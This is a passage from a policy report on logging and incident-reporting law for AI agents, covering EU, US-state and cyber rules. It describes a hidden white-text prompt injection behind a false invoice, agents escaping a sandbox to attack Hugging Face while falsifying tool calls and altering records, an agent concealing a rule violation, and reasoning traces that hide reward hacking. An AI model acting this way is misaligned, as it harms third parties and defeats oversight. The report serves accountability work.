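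Records should therefore also come from systems that the agent does not control. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted in their design, so each service records the requests it receives instead of relying on the agent's description of them. For the false invoice, the bank's record of the amount and account would still be reliable even if the agent had complete control of the furniture maker's computers. A separate approval system could likewise record the manager's click. For actions that stay inside the company, such as changes to the agent's memory, the operating system could send its log to a machine that the agent has no permission to access.

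Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design for independent records fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the organisations involved collude. The design also costs more, since several organisations have to keep records of the same event. Companies could reserve it for actions with serious consequences, such as payments to new accounts, and accept weaker records for the rest.

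A complete and accurate log can also endanger an investigation. Birkholz and colleagues warn that malicious instructions stored in a record may take effect when an AI system later reads it. Any full record of the false invoice would include the white text. Hugging Face and the outside reviewers used AI models to analyse their logs. A similar model reading the furniture maker's log might follow the instructions in that text and treat the payment as approved. Investigators can reduce this risk by limiting the model to read-only tools and checking its conclusions against the original records.

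### Reasoning traces as evidence

A reasoning trace may give the wrong reason for an action, even if the log preserves every word of it. The trace comes from the same model whose behaviour the investigator is trying to explain, and it may not include everything that influenced the result.

Traces are still often informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning during programming tasks to look for reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone, even when the monitoring model was the weaker of the two.

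*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a rule violation that appeared in an agent's trace but not in its answer to the user. The agent, built from an official tutorial, received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged a clear rule in its instructions and a way to comply with it, then broke the rule and considered how to conceal this. An investigator with only the answer would have missed the violation.

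Training can make traces less reliable. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

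How often a model mentions its shortcuts makes a large difference to what an investigator can conclude from a trace that mentions none. Suppose the investigator initially thinks a shortcut is as likely as not, and that a model that took none never mentions one. At the initial rate, with 11.2% of shortcuts left unmentioned, such a trace reduces the probability of a shortcut from 50% to about 10% (0.112 ÷ 1.112). At the later rate, with 36.4% left unmentioned, the probability falls only to about 27% (0.364 ÷ 1.364). The exact figures apply to one small run that was not part of any production model, but an investigator who does not know how a model was trained cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth for that model.

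Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning, but that policy may not be enough. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in simple training environments that penalised only the final output. When the model was penalised for admitting a certain form of cheating in its output, it also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Developers routinely train models based on their outputs, so they could make the reasoning traces less informative without grading them.

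OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some evidence on the other side. It treats this limitation as reassuring because a model that cannot easily control what it writes in its reasoning will have more difficulty hiding something there. The limitation varies between models, though. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually able to control its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. An investigator should therefore look for test results on the specific model involved and ask the developer whether training put any pressure on its traces.

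A trace is most useful as a source of leads that investigators can check elsewhere. If the trace of the false invoice includes "the email confirms that the manager approved the new account", an investigator can check whether the email contains that confirmation and whether the company's records show a real approval. A specific statement that matches other evidence deserves considerable weight. If the trace does not mention the white text, the investigator cannot conclude that the text had no effect.

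An investigator can test directly whether the white line caused the payment by running the model again. The investigator would give the same model version the original email many times, with a simulated payment tool, and then repeat the test without the white line. If the agent paid in 46 of 50 runs with the line and 2 of 50 without it, the line was almost certainly a major cause, whatever the trace contained. The test works only if the model provider has kept that version and the investigator has the full text the model received, which a log containing only hashes does not provide.

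## Which laws require logs or incident reports from AI companies?

An investigator's ability to rerun the false invoice case may depend on a legal duty to keep the text that the model received. A duty to report also matters, because authorities cannot investigate incidents they don't know about.

Lawmakers have mostly required either logs or incident reports, but not both. The European Union's AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" systems, a category that excludes many agents. California, New York and Illinois require the developers of the largest models to report certain incidents, but not to keep activity records.

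### Logging under the AI Act

The Act classes two kinds of AI as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices and lifts. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and running critical infrastructure.

Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act would not require the furniture maker to log the $48,000 payment even if it were based in the EU. If it also bought an agent that screens job applications, that agent would be high-risk, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 would govern its logs.

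Article 12 requires the system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people notice when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when someone has substantially modified it. The log must also help the deployer and the provider (the Act's term for the company that puts the system on the market) monitor the system in use.

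The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. It has no such list for the hiring agent, so the vendor might try to comply with entries like "ranking tool called, success". A regulator could object that such entries would not help anyone notice hidden instructions in an applicant's CV. The regulator would have the better argument, but the useful evidence might already be lost by then.

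Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough for the false invoice, which was discovered after six weeks, but it may be too short for hiring, where unfair treatment often becomes visible only across a year or more of decisions.

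The words "under their control" leave a gap when the hiring agent runs on another company's model, because the complete reasoning trace may exist only on that company's servers. The model company is not the provider of the hiring agent, so Article 19 does not stop it from deleting the trace after 30 days. Article 25 requires the agent's vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The vendor could use that agreement to secure longer storage, but the Act does not specify this.

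Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk one, which for an agent may take one sentence in the system prompt. For example, if the furniture maker told its general-purpose invoice assistant to rank job applicants, the company would take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 12.

### Does Article 12 require a standard format?

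The final text of Article 12 does not require logs to follow recognised standards, although some technical proposals for agent logs state that it does. That claim probably comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which required logging capabilities to conform to "recognised standards or common specifications". The legislators removed that requirement before adopting the Act in 2024.

Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may choose another method, but then has to show that its method is good enough.

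Two standards projects concern logs. ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, comes from the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It describes common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems. Companies are meant to use it alongside a risk management system, so they first work out what could go wrong and then choose which events to log. EN 18229-1 comes from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14 of the Act. Broadly, the European standard turns the Act's requirements into ones a company can check its product against, while the international standard supplies the technical detail on logs.

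Both were still drafts at the end of 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on the Act, aiming for late 2026. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, not when the standard is published.

Neither project is specifically about agents. A credit-scoring system takes in an application and returns a score, so a few kinds of log entry may be enough. An agent also calls tools, writes to its memory, hands work to other agents and asks people for approval. Under a risk-based standard, one company could decide to log all of these, while another might assess the same risks differently and log only the tool calls. Both logs would comply, but a regulator could not easily compare them. The optional fields in OpenTelemetry and OCSF create a similar problem.

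### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not count because the definition requires one of these outcomes.

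The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

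A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the furniture maker found that its hiring agent had been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, it would have to tell the agent's vendor first, and the vendor would have to file the incident report.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would bar the vendor from retraining the hiring agent without telling the authorities before anyone could rerun the rejected applications. Article 73 does not require the provider to attach logs to its report.

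### General-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" apply to the companies behind most leading agents. According to METR's (2026) comparison of AI laws, the rules generally cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, though the European AI Office can add smaller models or exempt larger ones. Article 55 requires developers to track and document serious incidents and report relevant information to the AI Office without undue delay, but it does not require automatic logs.

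The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more specific. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Its reporting deadlines match those of Article 73, with one addition:

| Harm | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
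| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

According to METR, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, set out any corrective measures and include relevant patterns from monitoring the model after release. The Code also calls for the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind those outputs, including the inputs. Developers could hardly supply this information without activity records, so they have a practical reason to keep them.

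The developer must retain its documentation of an incident for at least five years. This rule covers material gathered once an inquiry begins, but not logs the company deleted before it knew anything was wrong. For example, if OpenAI had stored its agents' transcripts for only a week, it would have lost many from early July before it discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July.

Companies that decline to sign the Code, such as Meta, must still comply with Article 55. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes Commission guidelines under which these companies should explain how their own measures meet the Act and may receive more requests for information.

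### Which dates apply now

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley identifies the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026 and in force from 27 July. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, also gives 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III.

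The Commission's proposed delay covered the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so its original date may formally stand. This probably matters little in practice, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems and the rule that defines them is in the postponed part. Under Article 111, most systems already on the market when the requirements start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly later. A hiring agent sold in 2026 could therefore run for years without the logs that Article 12 requires.

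Developers have had to comply with the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's usual threshold. Stricter rules apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that only uses an agent, like the furniture maker, has no duties under these laws.

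SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two will follow on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing of SB 315 to 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

All three laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". As AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) shows, it has four categories:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
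2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

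A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

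California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

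A report can be very short. California's form has to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, requires the first three in the developer's report. None of the laws requires the model version, the tools involved, a timeline or any activity records. A developer may amend its report if it learns more later, but does not have to.

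The duty to report covers every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to large ones. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California and New York keep the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries. California's annual summaries begin on 1 January 2027, according to CounselStack's copy of the reporting section of SB 53. New York's begin a year later.

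### Did the Hugging Face incident have to be reported?

SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the law's definition of a reportable incident to the break-in and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

The first three categories clearly don't apply. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

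That leaves the fourth category, which requires three things at once. The first is deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. METR and Redwood Research later found falsified tool calls and attempts to alter records, which make deception more likely. An authority would still have to decide whether the agents did this to get around OpenAI's monitoring or for another reason, such as satisfying the test's scorer.

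The incident must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. This exclusion covers tests meant to elicit deception against the developer, but ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, and the wording of the law supports them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but that reading is too broad.

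The hardest element to judge is whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the routes to catastrophe that the law names. But the law also requires a link to mass injury or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability raise such risks to some degree, and that this incident, which caused limited financial harm and no injuries, fell far short of that scale. The counterargument is that the law requires only an increase in risk, and several hundred agents coordinating an attack on an outside company seems to be good evidence of one. Either reading is defensible, since the law does not define "materially".

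California's officials took the narrower view. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, which contained the strongest public evidence of deception.

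This order of events illustrates a flaw that Arnold and Llerena identify in the definition. A report is supposed to inform the government about an incident, but under the fourth category the developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to file one. In this case, outside reviewers found the false tool calls by examining the agents' transcripts. A developer that keeps poor records, or does not examine them, may never learn that it had something to report.

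A clear duty to report the break-in would not have informed the public any sooner. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day, while California's deadline would have been 4 August. A duty triggered by an earlier event could have made more difference. If a law with a 72-hour deadline had covered the Artifactory takeover that responders found on 5 July, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to gather the facts that the leaders of the response lacked in order to write it. With a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face ended the attack.

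The case for a required report is stronger under the EU's rules, because the Code of Practice treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable even if they cause no deaths or vast damage. OpenAI would have had five days from becoming aware of the breach, until about 25 July. But the rules may not have covered one of the two models in the attack, which was unreleased, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The AI Office also could not enforce the rules until the following week.

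### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

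This definition would fit the break-in at Hugging Face well. It does not require death, deception or a billion dollars in damage, and the word "could" may extend it to some near misses. But it does require a threat to a third party. The warning signs from May to early July all arose inside OpenAI's network, so the company could have treated them as internal matters.

The main objection is cost. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that monitoring during training would burden smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he added that the safeguards might still be necessary. The objection is stronger against continuous monitoring, which takes engineers and computing power, than against a report of a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad triggers for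 brief reports and narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures. A company could send a simple notice while containing an incident and a fuller account afterward.

They also list questions that the fuller account should answer, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Activity records could supply many of these answers. Answering the question about earlier incidents would have revealed the events of May and June.

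OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one bill now before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy the material it requests for testing advanced systems, which could include code, training data and model weights. The bill focuses on evaluating models before deployment and does not set up a system of incident reports backed by activity records.

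A federal law could eventually replace the state reports. All three state laws let developers comply by following a designated federal rule if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter, though New York would still require copies of the federal reports. If Congress required activity records with each report, it could fill the gap in all three states.

### Where the duties meet

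For high-risk systems, Article 21 of the AI Act lets an authority that gives its reasons demand access to the automatic logs under the provider's control. This power is separate from the incident report, but after a report about the hiring agent, a regulator could use it to check the vendor's account against the log. For general-purpose models, Article 91 allows the Commission to request documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Both powers depend on the company having kept the records, and neither provides a common format for them.

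United States law is less closely connected to activity records. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they face penalties if they do not follow it. A developer that promised in its framework to keep agent logs for a year would therefore have to keep them, but developers can avoid this duty by not making the promise.

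New York's regulator has the most room to require more. The RAISE Act authorises it to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, so it could ask for a timeline or selected records without a new statute. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to undergo annual outside audits and give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs. These audits check whether a developer followed its framework and published the required documents. An auditor might examine logs to see whether the company handled incidents as promised, but does not have to reconstruct any incident.

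The table summarises the duties in each law. Other rules, such as those on cyber incidents, may apply to the same events.

| Law | Who must log | Who must report | What triggers a report | Must the company supply records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers build in logging; providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Providers, with deployers alerting them | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or breach of fundamental rights | Not with the report; providers must give access to logs on a reasoned request |
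| AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | Nobody has a duty to log automatically; signatories of the Code keep incident documentation for five years | Model developers | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | The Code requires a root cause analysis; the Commission can request more |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | No |
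| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | Frontier developers | The same definition as California | No, but the regulator may add requirements |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Nobody | Frontier developers | The same definition as California | Not to the state with a report; auditors get the materials they need from 2028 |

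## What do the rules on reporting cyber incidents teach?

The state laws on frontier AI are too new to show how companies behave once they must report incidents. Cyber incident rules have produced much more evidence, especially about what companies file and what they leave out. These rules also apply to some incidents involving agents, because a break-in is a cyber incident whether a person or an agent carries it out.

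### Four sets of rules

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about material cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular financial reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, will require operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers energy, transport, health, digital services and parts of manufacturing, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms.

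| | SEC Item 1.05 | CIRCIA | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company decides that an incident is material | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred, or a ransom payment | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others | An incident that affects critical services and crosses set thresholds |
| Deadline | Four business days after that decision | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report a month after the update |
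| Recipient | The public | CISA | National response team or authority | Financial supervisor |
| Contents | Nature, scope, timing and impact | Affected systems, the attacker's methods and the impact, under the proposed rule | Severity and impact first, then root cause and remedies | A standard template for each stage |
| Status | In force in June 2026; banks want it repealed | Final rule under White House review in November 2026 | In force through national laws, many of them late | In force since January 2025 |

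CIRCIA has taken the longest. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. It then set a target of September 2026 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026), which it also missed. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The final text is not public, so the details of CIRCIA below come from the 2024 proposal and may have changed.

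The SEC rule has survived a campaign against it. In a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, banking associations asked the SEC to rescind the rule, Item 1.05, and the parallel duty for foreign companies. SIFMA, a securities industry association, still treated both duties as binding in its April 2026 *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*. In June, the banking groups were still pressing for repeal while asking Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of cyber threats (Pape, 2026, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*).

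The furniture maker would probably not have to report under any of these rules. NIS2 does not list furniture among the kinds of manufacturing it covers, and a loss of $48,000 would hardly matter to investors in a listed company.

### Who decides that an incident matters

The SEC's deadline starts only when the company decides that an incident is material. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) gives the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total information available. To apply this test, the company must forecast the incident's consequences, often before anyone knows what the attacker took.

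At first, many companies filed without having decided whether the incident was material. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year, found that 26 companies had used Item 1.05. Only seven reported a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so in amendments. AT&T reported that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. SEC staff questioned why it had used Item 1.05.

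On 21 May 2024, a senior SEC official encouraged companies that had not judged a cyber incident material to report it under a heading other than the mandatory Item 1.05, such as Item 8.01, the voluntary category for "other events". Before the statement, 17 companies had reported cyber incidents under Item 1.05 and six under Item 8.01. From then until the end of 2024, nine used Item 1.05 and 28 used Item 8.01. The mandatory category's share fell from 74% to 24%, although the rule had not changed. The incidents may have differed somewhat between the two periods, but probably not enough to explain such a large shift.

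The pattern has continued. According to ComplianceHub's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026*, Debevoise had counted 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 by May 2026, with five in both groups. Few of the voluntary filings were followed by a finding that the incident was material.

This makes official counts misleading. In *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026), a language model labelled nearly 293,000 filings by what they described. It labelled 309 as cyber incidents, of which only 48 used Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, companies filed about two thirds of the incidents under other items. Some of the model's labels are wrong, but a regulator who counted only Item 1.05 filings would still have missed most of the incidents that companies disclosed publicly.

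The filings also contain little detail. The law firm Paul Hastings analysed 75 disclosures by 48 companies and found that fewer than 10% of the companies specified the material impact, according to a summary in Morrison's *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that there were fewer filings than expected and that they gave only the bare minimum of detail.

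Companies have some financial reason to disclose little about cyber incidents. Block examined 54 Item 1.05 reports and found an average share price fall of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Smaller companies' shares fell 7.49%, while larger companies' shares rose 0.43%. Block did not adjust for wider market movements, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the difference suggests that public reporting costs small companies more.

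Reporting under California's AI law depends on a similar judgement about whether an incident "materially" increased catastrophic risk. DORA relies more on facts that a company can look up. A financial firm must report an incident that affects critical services if it involves a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss, or if it crosses at least two other thresholds. These include costs of more than €100,000 and more than two hours of downtime for a critical service. A supervisor could check both against the firm's records. A comparable rule for agents might require a report when an agent uses credentials nobody assigned to it, or pays a new account without a recorded approval.

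Triggers of this kind can produce many reports. CISA estimated in its proposal that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations and generate about 210,000 reports by 2033. Companies objected that the definition of a reportable incident would flood the agency with minor cases, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Agents pose the same risk because they can make thousands of tool calls a day. The brief first reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest would make the volume easier to manage, especially if software could sort them.

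### Early notice, update, final account

A report written within days of an incident will be incomplete and sometimes wrong. Debevoise describes a company that first blamed a nation-state for an attack and later corrected this to a criminal group. Six companies said in their first filing what kind of data the attackers had taken or targeted, and nine others could say so only in an amendment.

NIS2 requires different information at each stage. Within 24 hours, the company states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours, it gives a first assessment of the severity and impact, with any technical signs of intrusion it has found. The final report, due a month after that assessment, describes the likely root cause and the remedies. The authority should respond to the first warning within 24 hours where possible, and offer guidance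 if the company asks for it.

If Hugging Face had followed this timetable from 11 July, when it detected the attack, its warning would have been due on 12 July and its notification on 14 July. Both would have described the attacker as unknown. By the final deadline of 14 August, Hugging Face knew that the agents were OpenAI's and could have corrected its earlier account. If the rules had required only a single report within 72 hours, the authority would have been left with the 14 July account of an unknown attacker.

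Updates to an incident report help only if they add new information. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that amended SEC filings often did not make clear when the company had learned the new facts. Most only confirmed that operations had resumed without material impact. DORA gives firms less freedom to omit details because its template specifies the fields for each stage. The first notice gives the time of detection and a short description, the update adds details such as the number of clients affected, and the final report adds the root cause and the costs.

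The banking associations argue that the SEC's deadline forces companies to disclose too early. According to freewritings.law's summary of their case, investors can sue over statements in these filings, so a company risks a class action if its early account turns out to be incomplete. But companies often file sooner than they must. The deadline is four business days after a company decides that an incident is material, yet Debevoise found that nearly half the companies filed within four business days of detecting the incident, and the median was 4.5. The objection applies less to a confidential notice to an agency than to a public filing, because investors never see the notice.

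Reporting speed also depends on whether facts reach the people who write the report. Flagstar, an American bank, stated on 25 January 2021 that it had "no evidence" of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that attackers had copied sensitive customer data. The SEC found that the staff in charge of disclosure received regular updates, but that Flagstar's procedures did not establish who should judge whether an incident was material, or how. Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. Similarly, others at OpenAI already had facts about the agents' message board that the company's leaders lacked.

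### One incident, many reports

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023) counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. A publicly traded US bank may have to notify its banking regulator within 36 hours, investors within four business days and, once the rules under the 2022 reporting law CIRCIA take effect, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours. These periods also start at different times. The CISA deadline runs from when the bank reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while the investor deadline runs from when it decides the incident is material. Staff must track these deadlines while still trying to stop the attack.

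The department recommended common definitions, a model timetable and a model form, and suggested exploring a single portal. Progress has been slow. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultant's account of a recent panel at the Government Accountability Office, reports that a utility can still have to report one incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. There are also new duties. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes a rule nearing completion in October that will require government contractors to report breaches within 72 hours.

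Under CIRCIA's partial remedy, a company will not have to report to CISA if it already gives another agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable and the two agencies have agreed to share it. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). But companies are not yet convinced, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's alert from October, still lists harmonisation first among the points to raise with the White House.

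The EU is trying to combine the channels instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. A company would file once, and the system would pass the report to the authorities responsible under NIS2, DORA, the General Data Protection Regulation and two other laws. Companies would not have to re-enter the same facts, but they would still need to work out which laws applied, because most of the laws would keep their own reporting triggers. The AI Act is not among the five laws, so a hospital whose diagnostic agent failed after a cyberattack could still have to report through two systems.

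The same could happen with AI incident reporting, since California, New York, Illinois and the EU already have separate rules. Legislators can agree on shared fields and definitions far more easily before companies build their reporting systems.

### Standard reports and different logs

Financial regulators have gone furthest in standardising the report itself. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE has roughly a hundred data fields, about half of them optional, in four groups: reporting details, incident details, impact assessment and incident closure. It covers operational failures as well as cyberattacks. It is also machine-readable, so a bank operating in several countries could fill in one set of data and send each authority the parts it wants. FIRE is voluntary,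 and each authority keeps its own reporting triggers and deadlines.

DORA's templates are compulsory and work on the same principle. They specify field names, permitted values and the stage at which a firm must fill in each field, so supervisors can count incidents by root cause or affected service without reading each report.

Suppose a bank's AI customer service agent sends refunds to the wrong accounts because it confuses two customer lists. The table uses invented entries to show how a report of this kind would relate to the bank's records.

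| Field in the report | Entry | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of detection | 3 March, 14:20 | The alert or the first complaint |
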